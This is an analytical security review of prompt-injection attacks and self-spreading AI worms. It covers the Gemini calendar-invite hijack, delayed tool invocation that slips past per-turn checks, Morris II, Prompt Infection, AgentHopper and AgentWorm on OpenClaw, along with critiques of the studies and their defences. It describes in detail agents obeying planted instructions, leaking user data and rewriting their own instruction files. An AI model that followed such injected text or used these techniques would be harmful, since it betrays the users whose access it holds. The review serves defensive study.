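Gemini's assistants have a central model, the orchestrator, and several agents that each handle one service. The orchestrator plans how to meet the user's request and calls the agents it needs. Google had put two barriers between the agents. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent sent only its final output back to the orchestrator, keeping the rest of its working text private.

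The attack used that output:

1. The attacker sent an invitation with instructions in its title, and Google Calendar stored it as an ordinary event.
2. The user asked Gemini about her week. The Calendar agent fetched her events and passed their titles to the orchestrator.
3. The orchestrator took the malicious title as part of the conversation. The title told it to do something the next time the user thanked it.
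4. The user said thanks, and the orchestrator called the Google Home agent, which opened the windows.

The orchestrator trusted the Calendar agent's output, although a stranger had written part of it. The Home agent then followed the orchestrator's instructions, as it is designed to do.

To reach the phone, the researchers had the orchestrator call the Utilities agent, which can open apps and web addresses on Android. The agent opened Zoom in the attacker's meeting, which streamed video of the user. In another version, it opened the browser at an address that contained the titles of the user's meetings. Neither attack required a software flaw in Zoom or the browser, since both normally open links.

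The invitation stays in the calendar after the conversation ends, so Brodt and colleagues class it as retrieval-dependent persistence. The assistant retrieves it again when the user asks about the days around the event. An invitation for a meeting three weeks away would probably have no effect until shortly before the meeting, so the attacker can roughly control the timing.

### Waiting for the user to reply

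The instruction was written to take effect only after the user thanked the assistant, so that it would get past one of Google's checks. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, the assistant would not open the user's email or documents in the same turn that it read untrusted text. But the check covered only that turn, while the text stayed in the context window for the rest of the conversation. Johann Rehberger, who later built the ChatGPT spyware, had found this gap in November 2023.

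Rehberger tested this with an email that told Gemini to find a document about cats in his Google Drive when he made his next request. Gemini summarised the email without touching the Drive. When he asked another question, it fetched the document and printed it. He calls this "delayed tool invocation". The action follows something the user has just typed, so it looks as though the user asked for it.

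He warned at the time that the impact would be high if Gemini gained tools that could change things as well as read them. In late 2024 he used the same delay to plant false memories in Gemini. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes a document about Einstein whose summary ended with an offer to tell the user more. If the user answered "yes", Gemini saved the false memories. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low.

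The delay here can be a few seconds, compared with weeks for a sleeper memory. Even a few seconds is enough to evade a check that ends with the turn.

### Fourteen scenarios and their ratings

Nassi and colleagues sorted their attacks into five classes and rated the risk of each one:

| Class | Scenario | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning one conversation | Abusive message read aloud | High |
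| | Spam | Medium |
| | Phishing | Very high |
| Poisoning long-term memory | Disinformation | Low |
| Misusing the same agent's tools | Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium |
| Calling another agent | Opening windows | Critical |
| | Turning on the boiler | High |
| | Switching lights | High |
| Opening phone apps | Downloading a file | Medium |
| | Locating the user | High |
| | Streaming video of the user | Critical |
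| | Stealing meeting titles | Very high |
| | Stealing emails | Critical |
| | Worm | Critical |

Eleven of the 14 attacks were new demonstrations. The phishing claim is based on the spam attack, which had already shown the user a link chosen by the attacker. The disinformation claim is based on Rehberger's memory attack. The worm is a proposal in which assistants would send stolen contacts to the attacker's server for the next round of emails, much as in ZombieAgent.

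The rating method comes from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cyber risks in cars. Impact is the worst of four scores, for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is best for the attacker. As the paper describes them, most of the attacks score as follows:

| Factor | What the attacker needs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop | 3 |
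| Expertise | A computing graduate's skills | 2 |
| Opportunity | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| User's part | A common request, such as asking about meetings | 2 |

The average is 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5, and 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". A grid then combines likelihood with impact to give the risk rating.

The paper concludes that 73% of the threats are high to critical, although its own list gives 10 of 14, or 71%. A bigger problem is that none of the six factors in the likelihood score measures how often the attack works when someone tries it, or how many people are trying. The evidence for the demonstrations is a set of videos without success rates. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, says in WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) that real prompt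 injections are "exceedingly rare". Both he and the researchers could be right, because an easy attack can still be uncommon.

The impact score has a gap too. It doesn't consider how long the harm lasts, so a false memory that returns in every conversation scores no higher than a single false answer. Disinformation, the only scenario in the long-term memory class, gets the lowest rating of all 14. (The paper's text calls its impact minor and its table negligible. "Minor" would have made the risk medium.)

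### What Google changed

The researchers reported the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. In a statement in the paper, Google lists more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and a classifier that looks for malicious instructions. It says it reran the original prompts and many variations, but gives no figures. It also calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

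Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) named calendar invitations as a possible carrier of prompt injections two months before Nassi and colleagues published their study. According to Nassi and colleagues, the defences it described were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests.

The two sides also disagree about how exposed an ordinary user was. Wen told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add events to a calendar. The researchers replied that some attacks had used an email subject or a document title instead of a calendar event. A stricter calendar setting would also do little against a colleague or former partner whom the calendar recognises as a known sender.

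Nassi and colleagues estimated what risk would remain after developers added five defences, including isolation between agents and a ban on one agent's output triggering another. They assumed that an attacker would then need an AI expert, a cluster of specialised processors and months of work. These assumptions lower the average to 7 ÷ 6, or 1.17, just below the upper limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any factor would raise the six most serious threats from medium to high, so the medium rating depends on small differences in judgement that nobody tested.

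Later events suggest that the estimate was optimistic, although Google's defences were not the same five. In *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), SafeBreach, where Yair works, describes getting past Google's new checks with ordinary phone messages. It reported the attack on 17 August 2025, the month the first study appeared. This time the attack also wrote to Gemini's long-term memory, which is tied to the user's account and so is also available on her tablet and smart speaker. Google confirmed a fix on 14 November. It has since written that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

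### Between agents, between apps and off the device

Brodt and colleagues classify lateral movement by the boundary that the attack crosses:

| Boundary | How the attack crosses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between agents in one application | One agent's output leads the orchestrator to call another agent | Calendar to Google Home |
| Between applications on one device | The assistant uses its permission to open other apps | Gemini to Zoom |
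| From one user's assistant to another's | The assistant copies the instruction into a message it sends | Morris II |
| To another AI application elsewhere | One application stores or publishes poisoned text that another later reads | A shared database or code repository |

The term "lateral movement" covers both movement within a single device, which makes the attack worse for one victim, and movement off the device, which can increase the number of victims. Anyone describing an attack needs to specify which kind took place. In the calendar attack, Zoom and the windows carry out an action but don't become infected or pass anything on, so the attack has no reproduction number.

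AI browsers can cross between applications without opening any other program. *IdentityMesh* (Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg, 2025) describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in assistant. The attacker posts a bug report on GitHub with instructions disguised as steps for fixing the bug. When a developer reviews the report with Comet's help, the assistant opens Gmail, where the developer is already logged in, reads the latest email and posts it publicly under the bug report. Gmail doesn't block the request because it comes from the user's own browser.

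The Samy worm also acted through its victims' logged-in sessions, but only on MySpace. Browsers normally stop code on one website from reading another site's pages. An assistant that can read and click on every open site bypasses that separation. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies inadequate isolation as the root cause of such attacks.

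### What the assistant can already do

The attacker in these cases uses only the access the user has already given the assistant, without stealing a password, so the same invitation can be harmless to one user and serious for another. The attacks that opened apps worked only on Android, where Gemini had permission to open them. An attacker can open a home's windows only if Gemini can control them.

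The number of routes an attacker could use grows faster than the number of services connected to an assistant. If six services can each both bring in outside text and carry out actions, there are 30 routes from one service to another (6 × 5), and a seventh service raises this to 42. Connecting a harmless-looking service may therefore give outsiders a new way into the sensitive ones.

The Cloud Security Alliance describes a demonstration at the 2026 Black Hat security conference in which a user asked Claude's browser extension to summarise an inbox. That one request led the extension to leak her Gmail, share her Google Drive and hand over her Slack, X and Claude accounts.

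### What confirmations and limits cost

A confirmation request works best when the user would notice that the action is wrong. Someone who has just thanked Gemini for reading out her calendar will probably say no if it asks whether to open the windows. Confirmation requests don't stop abusive or false answers, because the assistant gives those without calling a tool, so there is no action to confirm.

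Brodt and colleagues rate the burden on the user as medium, since the assistant keeps all its abilities but adds steps and delays. They also note that people make mistakes. If an assistant asks for approval ten times a day and its user faces one attack a year, only one request in 3,650 is malicious, and the user is used to clicking "yes". Approval requests may work better if they state where the data comes from and where it is going, as Lanyado and colleagues recommend.

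Asking users for confirmation less often would help. Rehberger's rule, under which an assistant asks only after untrusted text has entered the chat, would have covered delayed tool use, but an assistant that mostly reads email would still have to ask in nearly every chat.

Permission limits don't depend on the user's attention. Nassi and colleagues advise people to turn off every agent they can do without. Turning off the Home agent prevents an invitation from making Gemini open the windows, but it also prevents the user from asking Gemini to open them. After researchers at the security company Zenity attacked Comet, the password manager 1Password added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to require confirmation before filling in a password (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Both options remove some of the convenience people install a password manager for.

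A finer limit gives the assistant only the tools it needs for the current step. Replying to "thanks" needs no tools, so the assistant could not have used the Home agent. Brodt and colleagues rate the burden as medium for users but high for developers, who have to rebuild how the assistant assigns tools. The limit also helps less when one task needs several services. Lanyado and colleagues suggest giving each agent access to a single account, but concede that this doesn't always help. In their example, a customer support worker connects her assistant to several services to keep up with her workload. She asks it only to process new tickets and prepare replies, but a malicious ticket makes it copy internal documents and chat histories into a GitHub issue.

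## Morris II: a self-copying prompt in email assistants

The calendar attack on Gemini did not spread beyond its first victim, but an email assistant writes to other people, whose assistants may read its messages. *Here Comes The AI Worm* by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, first published in March 2024, introduced the idea of a prompt that spreads this way. Because students at Cornell wrote both, they named their attack Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988.

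### A prompt that produces itself

Most prompts make a model produce an answer. A self-replicating prompt makes the model reproduce the prompt as well, so that the next model to read the output receives the same instruction. Cohen and colleagues write this as

G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

where G is the model, x is the malicious prompt, w and y are harmless text around it, and ‖ means "joined to". The payload is the harmful part of the output, such as private details from the user's mail. It can differ from one victim to the next, but x has to come through each time.

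Morris II is only text and depends on each victim's assistant to run it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different kind of AI worm, a program that uses a language model to work out a new attack for each computer it reaches.

### From one mailbox to the next

The main version spreads in four steps:

1. The attacker sends an email containing the prompt. The recipient's software indexes it with the rest of her mail.
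2. Later she asks her assistant to write an email, expand a short draft or answer a message. The software retrieves the stored emails that most resemble the request, and the attacker's may be among them.
3. The model writes a normal reply, then adds a copy of the prompt and private details from the other retrieved emails.
4. She sends the reply. The next person's software indexes it, and the cycle starts again in a second mailbox.

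The attacker does nothing after the first email. He can't choose who gets infected next, because the prompt affects the text of the reply but not its recipient. The private details go to that recipient, so the attacker never sees them. The researchers describe the aim as embarrassing the users.

The first version of the study also included an attack with the prompt hidden in an image. It worked on assistants that automatically choose how to handle incoming mail, and it made them forward the message immediately rather than only after a later request retrieved it.

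### Whether the software retrieved the worm

For a January 2025 revision of their paper, Cohen and colleagues used 2,000 emails from the mailboxes of 20 employees of the energy company Enron, 50 sent and 50 received per employee. They added the worm to each mailbox and had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 3,000 drafts in an email client they had built.

Whether the software retrieved the worm depended heavily on the harmless text at the start of the malicious email. When the software retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it included the worm 77.1% of the time if the email opened with Wikipedia's description of Enron, but 19.5% of the time if it opened with congratulations. Retrieval also depended on the method of comparing texts. When the software retrieved 60% of the mailbox, it included the worm 57.1% of the time with Google's method and 19.9% of the time with a smaller one, GTE-small.

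With 70% of the mailbox retrieved, an email picked at random would have been included 70% of the time. Even the best opening barely beat that rate, presumably because the rest of the email consisted of instructions to a model and didn't resemble business mail.

The study's main result has the same problem. When the software retrieved 20 emails, the worm copied itself and leaked private data in about 20% of replies and expanded drafts. The researchers conclude that it would reach a new assistant about once every five emails. But those 20 emails were a fifth of the mailbox, so picking emails at random would have retrieved the worm 20% of the time.

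Real mailboxes are much larger. If the software retrieves 20 emails out of 10,000, and the worm is again no more likely to be retrieved than any other email, it appears in 0.2% of drafts. Suppose a user sends ten assistant-written emails a day, each to a different person with a vulnerable assistant. She would cause two infections a day with the small mailbox and 0.02 with the large one. An attacker who knows what she writes about could make retrieval more likely. Even at 0.02 infections a day, the worm would sustain itself if it stayed in the mailbox for more than 50 days, as many emails do.

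The conference version, Cohen's *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2025), renames the attack RAGworm and reports that each infected client infects 20 others within one to three days. At one infection per five emails, infecting 20 clients would take 100 emails to people whose assistants were not yet infected. Few people write that many in three days, so the reported rate would require either very heavy use or a worm that spreads more efficiently than the earlier one.

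### Whether the models copied it

To test copying separately, the researchers placed the worm in the context window every time and passed each output to the next employee, in chains of 20. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the prompt and its payload survived in more than 90% of cases up to the 11th step, whether the window held ten emails or 100. By the 20th step, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on the number of emails.

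They then compared four models with ten emails in the context window. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the worm nearly 100% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell to 64% by the 20th step, an average loss of about 2% per step. The researchers counted only exact copies, so a slightly altered prompt that still worked would have counted as a failure.

Retrieving more emails made the worm more likely to reach the model's context window, but it also made the stolen data less accurate. When ten emails were retrieved, 26% of the email addresses that Gemini 1.5 Flash listed did not appear in the user's mail, rising to 37% with 100 emails. The model often generated an address from someone's name.

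All four models date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved false memories about actions when Pulipaka and colleagues tested it. This suggests that a newer Claude might also refuse to copy the worm, but saving a note and writing a reply are different tasks. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 ways of attacking a system of six cooperating agents, and four changes to the system's design reduced the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The study did not repeat the Morris II experiment, but it suggests that much of the protection can come from the software around the model.

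### A detector that looks for copies

Cohen and colleagues also built a detector, the Virtual Donkey, which compares the model's draft with each email the model received. An ordinary reply shares some wording with earlier mail, while an infected one repeats a long passage. A small classifier uses three standard measures of overlap to spot infected drafts and warns the user before she sends them. The detector doesn't need a second language model, so it runs quickly and takes little compute.

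On the test data, the detector caught every worm and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless drafts, or about one in 66. The researchers then tried it on payloads, jailbreaks (text that gets a model to ignore its rules) and mail that it had not seen in training:

| Test | Worms caught, default setting | False alarms, default setting | False alarms if it must catch every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original worm, Enron mail | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
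| Payload that imitates a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Payload with a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Payload that advertises a shop | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| 20 unfamiliar jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

The paper's claim that the detector is robust is fairly well supported at the default setting, at least for Enron mail. Perfect detection doesn't carry over to most of the new tests, because the few worms the detector still misses look so much like ordinary replies that catching them means flagging at least half of all harmless drafts.

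The detector may not need to be perfect to stop a worm from spreading. If an infected assistant would otherwise cause two infections, and the detector misses 6.4% of worms, the reproduction number falls to about 0.13, provided that users heed the warnings. They may not, because if one draft in 10,000 contains a worm, a 1.5% false-alarm rate means about 150 false warnings for every real one.

A prompt that changed its wording with each copy would be harder to catch. The next model might still follow it, but the draft would share few phrases with the original email, and a threshold strict enough to catch it would flag more ordinary replies. Rewording is also a risk for the attacker, since part of the instruction may get lost. Cohen and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knew how it worked, and they acknowledge that such an attacker might defeat it.

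### What the worm takes for granted

The researchers call Morris II a "zero-click" worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the term means only that the victim doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. The application still has to index, retrieve and process the email automatically.

Automatic indexing is a realistic assumption for an assistant that searches a mailbox. Indexing only mail from known senders would give little protection after the first infection, because the worm then arrives from colleagues. Indexing only mail that the user has sent or answered would be safer, but the assistant would have less mail to search.

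The worm also depends on the infected reply being sent. In the Enron scenario, the assistant writes a draft and the user sends it, so she must fail to notice what it contains. She is unlikely to miss the version that steals data, which ends an email about gas prices with a block of instructions and a numbered list of private information. An attacker can make the instructions invisible, but the researchers concede that the list would still be visible. A single phishing link would be easier to miss, and if the assistant had permission to send mail by itself, the attack would not depend on the user overlooking anything.

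*Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that the Morris II study shows the worm is feasible, but not that one has spread through public email systems. The study's researchers disclosed their findings to OpenAI and Google, and ran their first experiments only on virtual machines to avoid accidentally releasing a worm.

### Prompt Infection: no person between the agents

Seven months after Morris II, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) moved the self-replicating prompt inside a single application. Many applications divide work among several agents, and often only the first reads outside documents. Lee and Tiwari hid a prompt in an email, PDF or web page for that first agent and tested whether it reached the others. The software passes each agent's output directly to the next, so the prompt doesn't need a mailbox, retrieval, or a person to send or approve the infected text. A user still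 has to ask the application to read the document.

When every agent could see the full message history, self-copying raised the success rate of scams and similar attacks by about 14% with GPT-4o and by 209% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent saw only part of the history, an attack that didn't copy itself often failed to get past the second agent. For data theft, however, which required several agents to cooperate, the non-copying attack did slightly better when there were more than three agents and all of them saw the full history.

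GPT-3.5 withstood the attack more often than GPT-4o, largely because it tended to do nothing or make an error. GPT-4o was better at recognising the attack, but also better at carrying it out once infected.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of GPT-4o agents that met in random pairs. They began by replacing one agent's instructions. The infection reached all ten agents in a small town after about five turns and all 50 in a larger one after about 11. Each agent meets only one other per turn, so infections can at most double each turn, and reaching 50 agents would take at least six turns.

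This spread depended on memory. Each agent retrieved three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. The malicious prompt manipulated that model into rating it 10 out of 10; without the manipulation, GPT-4o rated it 1.94 on average. At that lower rating, agents retrieved other memories instead, and the infection died out after three turns.

As a defence, Lee and Tiwari labelled each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. The labels alone lowered the attacks' success rate by only 5%, but they stopped every attack when combined with special symbols that mark text from other agents. The symbols alone had also stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded once the researchers found a way around them. Lee and Tiwari wrote all their attacks by hand, so an automated search might get past the combination too.

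### AgentHopper: no copying by the model

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger built a virus that spread through code repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep their work. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* describes how it worked on four coding assistants: GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro. A prompt hidden in a file made the assistant download and run a program. The program then added the prompt to the developer's other repositories and uploaded them to GitHub, where a colleague might download the infected code and open it with another assistant.

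In AgentHopper, an ordinary program, rather than the model, copies the prompt, so later copies are as exact as the first. Victims can use different products, because one prompt contained separate instructions for each of the four assistants. The developer doesn't have to send anything, though a colleague still has to fetch the code. The Virtual Donkey would not help here, since the copied prompt never appears in a model's output.

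However, AgentHopper needed flaws that let outside text run programs on a developer's computer. Such flaws were not rare at the time. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) counts more than two dozen vulnerabilities in coding assistants that Rehberger's project documented that month. The vendors have fixed the flaws AgentHopper used. Developers can also make such uploads harder by putting a passphrase on the keys that authorise them and turning on branch protection, a setting that restricts changes to important versions of the code.

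Rehberger gives no infection rates. He set the program to require his approval before it changed each repository, so that it could not spread to his own work.

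## AgentWorm: spread between OpenClaw agents

*ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that attacks OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Pulipaka and colleagues used for their simulated tests. A later version of the paper renamed the worm AgentWorm. Unlike AgentHopper, it needs no software flaw, because its targets already have permission to run commands, edit their own instructions and talk to other agents.

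### Files that load at every start

An OpenClaw agent runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or another messaging app. It can run commands, manage email and browse the web. According to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, and it became popular in late 2025. The security company Bitsight saw 679 installations exposed to the public internet on 27 January 2026 and 31,674 on 8 February.

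The agent's standing instructions are ordinary text files in a folder called the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* explains that AGENTS.md holds the operating rules and SOUL.md the agent's persona and limits, and that the software loads both in every session. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) lists seven files of this kind, one of them for tasks that the agent does in the background. In the notation of *ZoneClaw* (2026), a session starts with the context

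C₀ = W ‖ u

where W is the content of the files and u is the user's instruction. Anything written into W therefore has retrieval-independent persistence.

The agent can edit these files itself. This lets it keep its owner's preferences between sessions, such as a preference for short summaries, but it also lets a stranger change the agent's standing instructions by persuading it to make one edit. MEMORY.md, which holds long-term notes, is meant to load only in the owner's private session. AGENTS.md also loads in group chats, which makes it a better place for a worm.

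According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), the agent typically has its owner's privileges on the computer. By default, its main session also runs outside any sandbox, a sealed-off area that keeps programs from reaching the real files. Owners can add skills, which are packages of instructions and code from a marketplace called ClawHub. *Trojan's Whisper* (2026) describes skills as a routine way for the agent to gain new behaviour and permissions. ClawHub scanned skills for malware but did not require a review, and researchers have since found malicious ones in real use.

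### Written, run and passed on

AgentWorm's cycle has three phases:

1. An infected agent writes to another agent in a shared channel and persuades it to add the worm's instructions to its AGENTS.md. One entry goes among the start-up tasks, and another becomes a general rule for group chats.
2. When the second agent restarts, the software loads the file and the agent carries out the start-up task.
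3. The general rule makes the agent pass the worm on when it replies in a shared channel.

The Concept virus persisted in Word's template in much the same way, but Word ran its code automatically, whereas an OpenClaw agent has to agree to the edit. In the example Zhang and colleagues print, the target agent agrees because it mistakes the request for ordinary set-up advice from a colleague. If the target hesitates, the infected agent keeps arguing for up to eight turns, and can start again twice.

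An infected agent can spread the worm by sending a link to the attacker's web page, recommending a malicious skill or typing out the instructions in the chat. The researchers combined each method with three harmful tasks: collecting details about the computer, wasting its resources and opening a command channel to the attacker.

### What the trials found

Zhang and colleagues ran 50 trials for every combination:

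5 models × 3 routes × 3 tasks × 50 = 2,250 trials

A trial counted as a success only if the worm was in the file, the harmful task left its trace on the disk after a restart and the agent then passed the worm on in reply to a harmless message. This happened in 63% of trials. The first version of the paper breaks down the results for four of the models:

| Model | Web page | Skill | Text in the chat | All routes |
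|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |

For the total to come to 63%, the fifth model must have been somewhere near 57%.

Attacks delivered through skills succeeded most often, at 82% across the five models. GLM-5 refused most requests that came through a web page or the chat but followed nine out of ten that came with a skill. However, the researchers say they scripted parts of the experiment, including the pre-installed skill packages. The 82% therefore seems to measure how often an agent obeys a skill's set-up instructions, not how often the agent or its owner would install the skill.

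When the worm arrived as text in the chat, GLM-5 completed the cycle in 62% of trials with the task of collecting computer details and in 16% with the command channel. These results don't support the paper's claim that success does not depend on the harmful task at all.

Zhang and colleagues tested no leading closed models. They left out Claude because of regional access restrictions, and they report no results for GPT or Gemini. Some evidence suggests that a closed model would not have made OpenClaw safe. The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem is so bad* describes a demonstration by Zenity, which also attacked the Comet browser, that worked with GPT-5.2 and other models. A hidden prompt in a document led the agent to open a new chat connection for the attacker, who then set up a scheduled job that rewrote SOUL.md every two minutes. This gave the attacker lasting control of one agent,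 but Zenity did not test whether that agent could infect another.

### Carriers without symptoms

An agent can spread the worm without doing any of the harm:

| Model | Wrote it to the file | Ran the harmful task | Passed it on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

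Kimi often let the worm into its file but refused to run the suspicious command after the restart. It still obeyed the rule about group chats, since sending a colleague set-up advice doesn't look dangerous. In 15% of its trials (55% minus 40%), it passed the worm on without having run the command, which is more than a quarter of the trials in which it spread the worm.

Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". Their owners have no damage to notice, and security software that watches for harmful commands finds none. The next agent infected may use a more compliant model and run every command, so Kimi's caution protects its own owner much more than it protects others.

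### What gets lost on the way

The researchers restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 further trials, and the worm was still in the file in all 90. Text in a file stays there until someone removes it, so this result shows only that no agent removed the worm. The harmful task ran again at 78–90% of restarts on average, depending on the route.

They also let the worm travel through chains of up to five agents, with 30 chains for each route:

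| Route | Success per hop | Average length of chain |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 96% | 4.8 |
| Web page | 86% | 4.1 |
| Text in the chat | 74% | 3.0 |

A skill package or web page stays the same from one agent to the next, but when the worm travels as chat text, each agent's model has to write it out again and tends to paraphrase it. After a few hops, an order from a coordinator had become a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions for changing the file had become vague. If each hop succeeded 74% of the time, 22% of chains would survive five hops, compared with 82% if each hop succeeded 96% of the time.

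A constant 74% would also give an average chain of 2.2 hops, so most of these chains must have broken late, as expected if the text gradually degrades. This is weak evidence of degradation, because the web route shows the same pattern even though its text never changes. The paper does not name the model used for the restart and chain tests. Its stated default is MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant of the four in the table, and the worm would probably persist and spread less well on other models.

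The routes that lose nothing depend on a web page or a package that someone can take down, after which infected agents go on recommending something that no longer exists. Text in the chat needs no outside source, and its changing wording makes it harder for a filter to recognise, but it degrades as it spreads. Melissa had neither problem, because every copy of a macro virus can be exact and needs no central source.

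### How much cleaning is enough

To estimate how the worm would spread outside the laboratory, Zhang and colleagues modelled 40,000 agents that each meet five others per cycle. The simple reproduction number R, contacts per cycle multiplied by success rate, is 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 if the agents run on Kimi and 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 if they run on MiniMax.

The first version of the paper assumed that nobody ever cleans an agent. The worm then reaches everyone in the end, even with one contact per cycle. In the revised version, operators clean a fixed share c of the infected agents in each cycle, and a cleaned agent can catch the worm again. The outbreak settles at a steady level, called the endemic share, which follows from the paper's R₀, the rate of infection divided by the rate of clean-up:

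endemic share = 1 − 1/R₀ = 1 + ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 + R)

| Model | R | Endemic share, 5% cleaned per cycle | Endemic share, 50% cleaned per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.0 | 95% | 37% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 4.2 | 97% | 58% |

If half of all infected agents were cleaned in every cycle, roughly 15,000 to 23,000 of the 40,000 agents would still have the worm at any time. The paper concludes that even such aggressive cleaning "cannot prevent ecosystem-scale endemic infection".

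That is true of 50%, but it doesn't hold for cleaning in general. Early in an outbreak with an R of 2, one infected agent becomes three by the end of the cycle. If operators clean two of the three, the outbreak stands still, and if they clean more, it shrinks. For any R, one agent becomes 1 + R, and cleaning leaves (1 + R)(1 − c) of them. This is less than one when

c > R ÷ (1 + R)

which is also the point where R₀ in the paper's formula drops below 1. The threshold is 67% for Kimi and 81% for MiniMax. Beyond it, the paper's own equations predict that the worm dies out. One of its graphs shows this happening, in a population with one contact per cycle and 50% clean-up, where the threshold is only 39%.

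The paper measures time in cycles and doesn't convert them to hours, so it's unclear whether owners could clean agents that fast. If a cycle is a day, they would have to find and clean at least two-thirds of all infected agents daily, including the carriers that show no symptoms, which they won't manage by hand. A program that compares AGENTS.md with a trusted copy at each start might reach that rate if enough owners installed it.

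Slow cleaning also cancels much of the benefit of a more resistant model. Suppose a model accepted and passed on the worm only 6.5% of the time, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved false memories about actions when it had a memory tool. That rate comes from a different task, so it is only an illustration. With five contacts, R would be about 0.33. At 5% clean-up, the endemic share would still be 82%, because an infected agent would have about 20 cycles on average to infect others. Cleaning a quarter of infected agents per cycle would end the outbreak.

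### Five contacts, and everyone equally likely to meet

Nobody measured the figure of five contacts. The model also assumes uniform mixing, where any agent is equally likely to meet any other. An agent whose only contacts are five others in a family chat can infect each of them once, and then has none left to infect until someone cleans one. The worm can spread further only through an agent that also belongs to another group. Such grouping would slow the spread considerably, and some outbreaks would stay inside the group where they began.

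Hubs have the opposite effect, as they do for computer viruses. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, can put one agent in contact with many others.

OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) assumes that each gateway, the program through which messages reach the agent, has one trusted operator. It recommends separate gateways for people who don't trust each other. An owner who follows this advice and restricts who can message the agent may expose it to very few dangerous contacts. The tests, however, used default configurations in a channel that any outsider could join.

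The success rate that goes into R is open to question too. It allows up to three attempts on each target, and on the first attempt alone it was 22% for Kimi and 62% for MiniMax. But it also requires the harmful task to run, which isn't necessary for spread, so here the paper underestimates its own worm. Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold as follows:

| Assumption | Cleaning needed per cycle, Kimi-K2.5 | Cleaning needed per cycle, MiniMax-M2.5 |
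|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 67% | 81% |
| First attempt only | 52% | 76% |
| Count every agent that passes the worm on | 73% | 83% |
| One contact per cycle | 29% | 46% |
| Twenty contacts per cycle | 89% | 94% |

The number of contacts affects the projection most and has the least evidence behind it. Zhang and colleagues accept that real spread would be slower than in their tests, since busy channels dilute the worm's message and people might notice an odd request to change a configuration file. The projection is useful for comparing defences, but I would not trust it as a forecast of how many agents a real worm would reach.

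### The setting that stopped it

Zhang and colleagues first tried adding warnings to the agent's own instruction files, based on advice that circulates among OpenClaw users. A general warning to be cautious lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 55% across four models. A rule to treat outside content as data lowered it to 53%, and an explicit ban on changing the configuration files at a stranger's request lowered it to 37%. Even with the ban, half of the attacks through skills succeeded. Once the worm's instructions are in AGENTS.md, they have the same authority as the warning, and the models often followed whichever was more specific.

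The next test restricted the commands that an agent could run. The harmful task never ran, so by the paper's definition the attack failed every time. But agents still wrote the worm to their files in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, because OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool.

Sandboxing prevented infection in all 180 trials. The agent could still agree to change AGENTS.md, but the change went into a temporary copy that the software deleted at the end of the session. This result is more convincing than the percentages above because it does not depend on the model's judgement.

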